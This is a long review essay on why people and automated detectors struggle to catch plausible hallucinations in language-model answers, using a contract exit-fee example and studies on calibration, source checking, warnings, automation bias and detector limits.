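Familiarity and consistency are less reliable signs of accuracy when a model answers questions about a document. Because a model tends to fill gaps with what is typical, a wrong figure may well feel more familiar to readers than a correct but unusual one. An unsupported claim also tends to fit the rest of the answer, because the model generated it as a continuation of that text.

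Replacing "true" with "supported" in the formula shows what this means for a reader. If 95 percent of the claims in an answer are supported, and the unsupported ones read just as well, then 95 percent of the fluent claims are supported. A reader who accepts them all is right 95 percent of the time. That good record is part of the problem, because the reader has also accepted every unsupported claim.

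The job market gives some evidence that language models weaken the old cues. Galdin and Silbert found that once the models were widely used, well-tailored applications no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort. Here, though, the cue lost its value because weaker applicants could produce text as polished as stronger applicants could. The argument about hallucination concerns differences within a single model's output, so the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues are more relevant.

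They compared the participants' ratings with the model's own internal probability that its answer was correct, which readers normally can't see. One comparison used the AUC:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal probability | AUC of readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

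Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The model had information about which of its answers were doubtful, but its explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

The other comparison was about calibration, which is whether answers that a person rates at 90 percent turn out to be correct 90 percent of the time. The researchers sorted the ratings into groups by level of confidence and calculated

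calibration error = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |average confidence in group m − share correct in group m|

where nₘ is the number of ratings in group m and N is the total. If participants rated ten answers at 90 percent and six were correct, that group's error would be 30 percentage points. Readers' ratings had a much larger error than the model's internal probabilities, a difference that the researchers call the calibration gap. With GPT-3.5, the readers' error was about 29 points, mostly because they were too confident.

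A reader can have good calibration without discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right half the time and a reader gives every answer a 50 percent chance of being right, the reader is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers are wrong. Likewise, a manager who knows only that 5 percent of a model's claims are unsupported can't tell which ones they are.

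The AUC of about 0.6 in the table is poor but better than guessing, so the cues in the explanations did carry some information. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" on doubtful answers and "I am sure" on safe ones, both gaps narrowed. The uniform tone of model output therefore comes from how developers train models, including on human preferences, and developers could change it. In the multiple-choice experiments, better-matched wording helped people see which answers to doubt but didn't make their own final answers more accurate, because they didn't know what to put instead. Doubt is more useful to the manager with a contract to hand, who then knows which clause to look up.

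### Being suspicious and being able to tell

It might seem that readers just need to trust language models less. Signal detection theory shows why this helps less than one would expect. It separates a reader's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, from bias, which is a general inclination to accept or reject. If a reader accepts a share H of the supported claims and a share F of the unsupported ones, the usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

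d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first formula gives sensitivity, which is zero if the reader accepts both kinds of claim equally often. The second gives the criterion, a measure of bias that is negative for readers who lean towards accepting claims and positive for those who lean towards rejecting them.

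Suppose a manager accepts 90 percent of supported claims and 70 percent of unsupported ones. The manager's sensitivity (d′) is 0.76 and bias (c) is −0.90. After a talk about hallucinations, the manager accepts 65 percent of supported claims and 35 percent of unsupported ones. The bias is now 0, but d′ is 0.77, almost unchanged. In a report with 95 supported claims and five unsupported ones, the manager now rejects about 24 more supported claims and catches fewer than two more unsupported ones.

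The talk contained no information about which claims were unsupported, so it didn't raise sensitivity. Likewise, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with human observers, changing the rewards for right and wrong responses moves people's criterion without changing what they can perceive. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern for warnings about misinformation, although its readers were language models rather than people. For one Llama model, three of the interventions raised the criterion c by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. One exception was an instruction to be sceptical, which raised another model's AUC by 0.094.

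Suspicion can also help indirectly, by making people think harder or look for evidence. In four experiments, Alter and colleagues (2007) found that people relied less on intuition and solved logic problems better when something made the task feel difficult, such as a hard-to-read font. They suggest that the feeling of difficulty prompts more careful reasoning. If they are right, a fluent answer has the further disadvantage of not giving readers that prompt. But solving logic puzzles in a hard-to-read font is very different from checking a contract, so the experiments at most suggest that this happens with fluent answers.

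*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people rated short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). The researchers wrote the false texts to match the true ones in length and tone, and invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty". Participants had no source and no expertise in the topics. Without any label, they gave false texts an average of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a "Made with AI" banner, the average for false texts fell to 5.04 and the average for true ones rose to 6.70. The banner seemed to help people tell them apart, which at first appears to contradict the point about general distrust.

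The topics of the texts could also explain these results. Without the banner, the false texts were always about silk or matcha and the true text was always about quantum computing. With the banner, the topics were reversed. If people find texts about silk and tea more believable than texts about quantum computing, both results would follow, and neither would be much evidence about the effects of fluency or labels. Still, one participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

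### Explanations, and whether readers notice

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning along with an answer, which ought to give readers something better than tone to judge by. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether it does. Participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and they had no source to consult. Each person judged four correct and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every right judgement. The five groups, of about 25 people each, saw different things with the answers. The values of d′ and c below follow from the published acceptance rates.

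| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against helped. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, and their sensitivity was the highest of any group. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3 percent,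 compared with 41.9 percent for full reasoning and 40.9 percent for arguments on both sides. Each acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the differences between the kinds of explanation may well be due to chance.

Two findings are more robust. First, readers were bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in every condition. Even with a d′ of 0.57, someone without bias would judge only about 61 percent of answers correctly. Second, readers who saw full reasoning or one-sided arguments were also more inclined to accept answers, regardless of any effect on sensitivity. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, also found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, in that case to general knowledge questions.

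The participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more answers and judged them less accurately. They accepted 86.7 percent of these answers and were right in 55.8 percent of their judgements, compared with 35.6 percent and 66.7 percent when they found the reasoning unhelpful. The reasoning they found unhelpful more often led to a wrong answer, which suggests that model output does contain some signs of error.

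It is harder to show that readers miss errors, because they can't report the ones they don't notice. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 68 percent had come across a hallucination, and most of these had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. Such a survey mainly captures clumsy errors, and one respondent acknowledged that there might be others: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

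The last round of the study by Oliveira and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because the evaluators' task was to report errors. One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini's answer correctly stated that there was no such charter, but then listed changes to it. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, although all were academics who knew the purpose of the study.

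Readers can, however, learn to stop relying on a cue that no longer works. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online job market after it introduced a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by 52 percent. The drop was immediate and was larger among experienced employers, who began to focus more on applicants' work histories. This is evidence against the idea that readers will trust fluent text indefinitely. But these employers had work histories to consult, and employers eventually see whether the person they hired can do the job. A manager who budgets for a contract exit fee that a language model invented may never discover the error, especially if the company stays until the end of the term.

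### Readers who know the subject

Knowledge helps readers a great deal in judging a model's answers. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer. Among people who saw no explanation, those who said they knew it immediately judged 80 percent of the model's answers correctly. Those who thought they might solve the problem given time judged 47.4 percent correctly, and those who said they couldn't solve it 46.7 percent, no better than chance. People who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before they saw the model's, which probably also helped them resist a wrong one. Among people who saw the model's full reasoning, those who said they knew the answer immediately judged only 63.6 percent correctly. Perhaps some of them abandoned a correct answer after reading a long argument, but the groups are too small to tell.

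Steyvers and colleagues found no such benefit. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50 percent had an AUC of 0.600, and the others had 0.579, a difference that could be due to chance. The two results are compatible because knowing the answer to a particular question lets a reader recognise a wrong one, whereas feeling knowledgeable about high school physics does not. People without that specific knowledge also gain little from overruling the model. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments changed the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

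For questions about a document, the specific knowledge that matters is what the document contains. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of service contracts would catch a rule that no court would enforce, but wouldn't know from that experience whether a particular contract has a clause on early exit. The experience may even mislead the lawyer, who would expect such a clause and might not be surprised to read about one. People who have read the contract are best placed to notice an invented early-exit fee, but they are also the least likely to ask a language model what the contract contains.

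Nearly all the evidence on readers comes from exam questions, trivia and short texts, where people had no document to check the answer against. The exception is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators had the source passage but little time to read it. They still approved many wrong answers, so having the source is not enough when readers have little time to use it.

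## Whether people check answers and whether checking works

A manager who doubts the 16,000-euro exit fee can check the contract instead of judging the figure by how it reads. Chatbot companies recommend checking, in lines such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The advice helps only if people follow it and find the error when they check.

### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, and people can attempt it without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

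Any of the three can occur without the others. The manager might suspect the fee is wrong but include it in the budget anyway because the deadline is that afternoon. Or the manager might open the contract, find the monthly price and the rule about month 12, and still wrongly conclude that the fee is correct. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot produces doesn't rely on the fee, but hasn't verified anything either.

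Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. According to their summary table, all 18 examined reliance, six also examined verification and two also examined scepticism. Ten looked at reliance alone, and none covered both scepticism and verification. This gap is their main finding, and it limits what the research can explain. If a warning makes people accept fewer wrong answers, for example, they may have found the errors or they may have become less willing to accept any answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), whose study is in the review, looked more closely at how people come to accept an answer by recording what 77 people did while working with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Some of those who relied on it most had hesitated over a false statement before accepting it.

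People can doubt an answer because of something in it, such as a contradiction, or because they know that certain kinds of content, such as quotations or medical advice, are risky. None of the studies in the review, which appeared in June 2026, had compared different kinds of content within one experiment. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) has since done so, with 5,151 people and questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whether or not they came with sources or a confidence label. But they only rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether more doubt leads to more checking.

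### Why a missing clause is harder to check than a wrong one

Suppose the model had answered that the contract runs for 36 months. The manager could find the error by reading a single clause, which sets the term at 24 months.

Claim (c), the 16,000-euro fee, is unsupported in a different way, because no sentence in the contract contradicts it. To confirm that the contract has no rule on early exit, the manager has to read all of it, including the annexes and any amendments. If a 300-page contract did contain a contradicting sentence, someone reading from the beginning would find it after about 150 pages on average and could stop there.

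Stopping early leaves more doubt than one might expect. Let p be the probability, before reading, that the contract has a clause on exit fees, and let f be the share of the contract that the manager has read without finding one. If the clause could be anywhere, the probability that it exists is now

p × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − p × f)

A manager who has seen exit fees in most other contracts, and has just read about one in the answer, might start with a probability of p = 0.95 that this contract has one. After the manager reads 80 percent of the contract without finding it, the probability is still 0.79, and after 95 percent it is 0.49. The more plausible an invented clause is, the more of the contract the manager has to read before concluding that it isn't there.

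Headings and a text search save time, but the clause might call the fee a "termination charge", "compensation" or a "minimum payment", so finding nothing under "exit fee" is weak evidence that there isn't one. A partial check can even reassure the manager, because the 4,000 euros and the twelfth month are where they should be and the multiplication is correct.

A citation leaves much less to check. If the answer cites clause 7 for the fee, the manager only has to read clause 7. If that clause contains no fee, the manager knows not to rely on the claim as it stands, although the contract could include a fee elsewhere.

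### How many people open the source

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States. Most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the chatbot's sources.

In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people seldom hovered over references or clicked on them. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Users were still highly satisfied, even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate. These results don't necessarily conflict with the survey, because "some of the time" can mean rarely, and a click count misses anyone who checks with a separate search.

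*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how many people open sources and what they gain from it. The researchers gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

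Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5 percent when there were no links. Opening a link seems to help, though part of the difference may be that more careful people click more. Although the links were real and relevant and their content was mostly accurate, people who opened one when Theta was wrong still failed to reach the right answer nearly two thirds of the time.

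### Sources, explanations and contradictions

The same experiment shows how sources and explanations affect how much people rely on answers. The d′ values below measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and are calculated from the published rates.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
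| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the study used questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But when a wrong answer had both an explanation and sources, people accepted it almost as often as when it had neither. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most people hadn't opened them.

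Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. For the question about Brazil, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million, about half of South America's 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, and with only three, other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. The 16,000-euro fee contradicts nothing else in its answer, so a reader wouldn't have this clue.

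In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) came close to testing what would happen if everyone had to look at some evidence. They asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine answers each on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three correct answers, three with a minor error and three with a major one, all produced by language models at the researchers' request. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw Google's top three results for the question. A third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

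| Group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than answers with minor errors. The gap grew to 0.62 points when they were shown search results and 0.74 when they searched themselves. Answers with minor errors still averaged about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale, although about 91 percent of the searches had turned up a correct answer. People often failed to notice a small discrepancy even when the right information was on the screen.

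Both groups with search results also thought less of the model afterwards. If a company makes its chatbot easier to check, customers may therefore like the chatbot less.

### When the reference is real but doesn't support the claim

Checking is harder when a reference looks right but isn't. In tests by Fan and colleagues, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions had such references.

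Academic researchers ought to be better than most people at checking answers. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them (11 PhD students and five postdocs) think aloud while using chatbots for tasks they had already planned. Several received sources whose titles or descriptions fitted the question but which, on closer inspection, didn't support what the answer implied. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". One participant, who had received a paper with a relevant title that had nothing to do with the question, said, "I wouldn't know that until I really checked the paper".

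Finding a claim inside a source was also difficult. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and got no results, but found the passage after dropping "theory". Other participants' searches failed because they couldn't remember the model's exact wording or because the model had rephrased the source. A search with no results can therefore mean that the model paraphrased the source or that it made the claim up, and the reader has to read the paper to find out which. Readers can also miss a useful source by relying on an unsupported label. Another participant discarded a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

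The participants often had reasons for not checking. Six put it off until they needed the information for their own work, though Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this moment may never come. One noticed that a summary had "GPT-4" where the paper had "GPT-4V", decided it made no difference and moved on. People who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, whereas those new to a topic often didn't check, even though they had the most to gain from it. One participant, who had received false quotations before, checked a quotation, found it was genuine and didn't check the next two.

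The study is too small to show how common any of this is. It probably also understates how often people skip checks, because they often decide not to check too quickly to say so aloud.

### General warnings and specific ones

The easiest way to encourage checking is to always display a notice that the system makes mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their mind. Students changed 15.3 percent of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9 percent with it.

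The title of that paper is a little too strong. The students paid so little attention to ChatGPT's advice that a warning could hardly have reduced its influence. Since both diagnoses fitted each case, the experiment also couldn't show whether a warning helps people find errors. Other evidence does support the title's claim, however. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. They also describe one by Bo and colleagues (2025), in which 400 people received a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow.

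A confidence label on each answer is more specific, but people disagree about what it means. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In the large experiment, confidence labels and sources had only small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

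Another approach is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, and another had suggestions from a simulated AI system. A third group had the same suggestions and was also told which kinds of item the system usually got wrong, for example that it was right only 20 percent of the time on those items.

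Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising and credit it with better error verification in all three tasks, which is more than the data support. People with the notes did better overall than people working alone in two of the three tasks, but they didn't do significantly better overall in any task than people who had the suggestions without notes. Each task had two groups of items on which the system was usually wrong. The notes significantly improved accuracy over the suggestions alone in only one of these six groups, pictures of two woodpecker species. With the fake reviews, knowing that the system was probably wrong didn't help, perhaps because people couldn't tell what the right answer was, as with the exam questions in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

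### Automation bias

People sometimes do worse with a machine's suggestion than they would alone, because they accept it uncritically. Researchers call this automation bias. It also occurs when the suggestion involves no writing, so it is different from being persuaded by good prose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) examined how people use AI suggestions when judging photographs of meals. Participants, 199 of whom were included in the analysis, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten and replace it with something similar. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. To make others think first, the researchers had them request the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

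| Condition | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Thinking encouraged first | 57% | 27% |

On questions the system got wrong, people without it chose the right ingredient about half the time. People who saw its suggestion immediately almost never did, and they followed the wrong suggestion 64 percent of the time. Making people think first reduced that to 48 percent and more than tripled their success on those questions, but they still did much worse than people who had no suggestion. None of the three ways of slowing people down was clearly better than the others. People also tended to trust and like the system most in the conditions where they performed worst, so satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to choose a design.

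Professional training doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

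The physicians in the comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so part of the difference may come from the other group lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these effects, as the group without AI does in the experiment with meals.

In a follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark result and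 the case ratings together, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Unlike a general warning, the traffic light indicates which recommendation to examine, but a physician who goes by it relies on the other three models to detect the error.

### What a spot check can find

Checking every claim in a long report takes time, so a reader may decide to check a sample. Suppose a report has 50 claims, two of them unsupported, and the reader checks five at random, or 10 percent. The chance that the sample misses both is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of finding at least one is only about 19 percent. In general, if a report has k unsupported claims and the reader checks a share q of all claims, the chance of finding at least one is about

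1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Unsupported claims in the report | Check 10% | Check 25% | Check 50% | Check 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 75% | 96% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If two of 50 claims are unsupported, a reader would have to check 39 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two, and could still miss the other.

These figures assume that readers who check an unsupported claim recognise that it is unsupported. If checks succeed only 37 percent of the time, as they did when people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a link for a wrong answer, the 19 percent falls to about 7 percent.

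Choosing claims deliberately works much better than choosing them at random. If ten of the 50 claims are about money or deadlines, and both unsupported claims are among them, checking five of those ten at random has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. The reader has to know which kinds of claim are risky, though, because a bad guess would be worse than a random sample.

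Random samples are more useful for estimating how reliable a system is. A company that checks five claims in each of 100 such reports would expect to find about 20 unsupported claims among the 500, which gives a fair idea of the 4 percent error rate. It would still miss most of the unsupported claims in those reports.

### Fewer errors, less checking

The reader who checks five claims in each report finds nothing wrong in about four out of five reports, although every report contains two unsupported claims. More than half the time, they will find no errors in any of the first three reports. They could easily conclude that checking is unnecessary, much like the researcher who stopped after finding one genuine quotation.

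As models improve, this experience becomes more common. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the worry that people might stop checking altogether once AI is accurate often enough. That could be a reasonable decision, because checks become less valuable as unsupported claims become rarer, and at some point they aren't worth the effort. If relying on an unsupported claim costs 1,000 euros and a check has a 50 percent chance of revealing the problem, checking a claim is worth 25 euros when 5 percent of claims are unsupported, but only 2.50 euros when 0.5 percent are.

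These experiments can't show how much less people check when errors are rare, because errors were common in all of them. In the study of meals and the study of birds, reviews and satellite images, the simulated systems were wrong about a quarter of the time. Theta was wrong half the time, and two thirds of the answers in the search experiment contained errors. People who see one unsupported claim in a hundred may well be less alert than these participants.

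But less checking doesn't have to mean more harm. If a share r of claims is unsupported and the reader's checks catch a share v of those, then the number of unsupported claims that get through per 100 claims is

100 × r × (1 − v)

| Situation | Unsupported claims | Caught by the reader | Missed per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful reader | 5% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Better model, less careful reader | 1% | 10% | 0.9 |
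| Better model, no checking | 1% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Slightly better model, no checking | 3% | 0% | 3.0 |

In the second row, whose figures are invented, the reader misses 90 percent of unsupported claims instead of 40 percent, yet lets through fewer than half as many. More unsupported claims get through only if the share the reader misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. This happens in the last row, where the share missed grows by a factor of 2.5, from 40 to 100 percent, while the error rate shrinks by a factor of only about 1.7. The experiment with meals also supports this reply. People with the AI system did far worse when it was wrong, but they did better overall because it was usually right.

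Still, the reply is based on the number of errors rather than the damage they do. The errors that remain in a better model may be the most plausible ones, and people may use it for contracts that they would previously have given to a lawyer. They may also use it more. If the rate of missed claims falls from 2.0 to 0.9 per 100 but a company relies on three times as many claims as before, more unsupported claims end up in its decisions.

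## Why software detectors miss plausible errors

Software can compare every claim in a report with the source, which few readers have time to do. These programs, called detectors, usually score a claim or an answer and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. But most detectors measure traits that supported claims only tend to have, such as wording similar to the source's or consistent answers, and plausible errors often have those traits too.

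| Type of detector | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Source and answer | How close they are in wording or meaning |
| Entailment model | Source and one claim | The probability that the source entails the claim |
| LLM judge | Source, answer and an instruction | A language model's verdict |
| Repeated sampling | Several answers from the model to the same question | How far the answers agree |
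| Probe | Internal activity of the model that wrote the answer | How far that activity fits a supported answer |

### The wrong number in the right sentence

A similarity measure turns the source and the answer into lists of numbers, called vectors, and compares them. The usual comparison is the cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors with nothing in common. As the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains, these methods assume that a faithful answer is close in meaning to its source.

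In the simplest version, each vector records which words a sentence contains. Suppose the contract reads "Either side may leave on 60 days' notice after month 12". If the answer changes 60 to 90, ten of the eleven words still match, and the cosine is 10/11, or 0.91. A correct paraphrase, "After a year, both parties can terminate with sixty days' warning", shares only two of its eleven words with the contract, so its cosine is 0.18. Modern systems use embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that newer retrievers also compare. These systems would score the paraphrase much higher, but changing 60 days to 90 would still lower the score only slightly.

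In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set detectors to catch about 95 percent of hallucinations and counted how many faithful answers they flagged by mistake. The main detector combined embeddings, an entailment model and a word-by-word comparison. When the hallucinations were answers to other questions, it flagged no faithful answers. On HaluEval, where the hallucinations are wrong answers from ChatGPT that are close to the source, it flagged every faithful answer. On RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages, it flagged 88 percent of the faithful answers.

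On HaluEval, the detector still flagged 90 percent of the faithful answers when set to a less demanding target of catching 80 percent of hallucinations. Flagging 80 percent of all answers at random would have caught about as many hallucinations and flagged fewer faithful answers. HaluEval's errors came from ChatGPT, which had been prompted to produce wrong answers that sound right, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. The RAGTruth result is therefore better evidence about ordinary use, and it isn't much more encouraging.

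### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model addresses the right question more directly. It takes a passage and a sentence and estimates the probability that the passage entails the sentence. To score a whole answer, Sinha's version finds the passage that best supports each sentence, then takes the score of the weakest sentence:

support = min over sentences of (max over passages of P(passage entails sentence))

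In an invented example, the contract answer gets 0.98 for the 24-month term, 0.95 for the notice rule and 0.60 for the 16,000-euro fee. Its overall score is the lowest of the three, 0.60, so it passes if the threshold is 0.5. The fee could plausibly get a score like that because the monthly price and month 12 are both in the contract. Entailment models learn from examples labelled by people, who often accept what a reasonable reader would infer. When labelling, they may not have given much weight to the stricter test of whether the claim could be false while everything in the source is true.

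An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether a source supports an answer. On HaluEval, GPT-4o mini as the judge wrongly flagged only 7 percent of the faithful answers, compared with 57 percent for a combination of two entailment models. But it caught only 67 percent of the hallucinations, while the entailment models caught 93 percent. The judge was still clearly better than embeddings, which Sinha estimates would wrongly flag about 78 percent of the faithful answers if set to catch the same share of hallucinations.

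A judge's training may explain some of these misses. Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUCINOT*, cite the hypothesis that language models trained on similar data develop similar internal representations of facts. They work for AIMon Labs, which makes a detector that uses one model's knowledge of the world to check another's answers. That knowledge is useful for checking public facts, such as where the Louvre is, but it could be a drawback for checking a private contract. A judge trained on thousands of contracts with exit fees may rate an invented exit fee as plausible, just as the model that wrote it did.

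### Hard cases in 2024

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) created the first version of the hard test set that Tamber and colleagues later used for FaithJudge. They took summaries by ten language models and kept the articles for which five popular detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the unsupported passages. This version contained 660 summaries of 66 articles.

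The annotators had two labels for borderline cases. "Questionable" meant that people could reasonably disagree about whether a passage was a hallucination. "Benign" meant that it clearly was one, but that common sense, logic or world knowledge supported it and a reader would accept or even welcome it. All other hallucinations were "unwanted". The choice of labels to count made a large difference:

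| Model | Unwanted only | Including questionable | Including benign too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

The figures are shares of summaries, and they are high because the articles were difficult. A detector can't match all three columns, so some apparent detector errors are disagreements about what to count.

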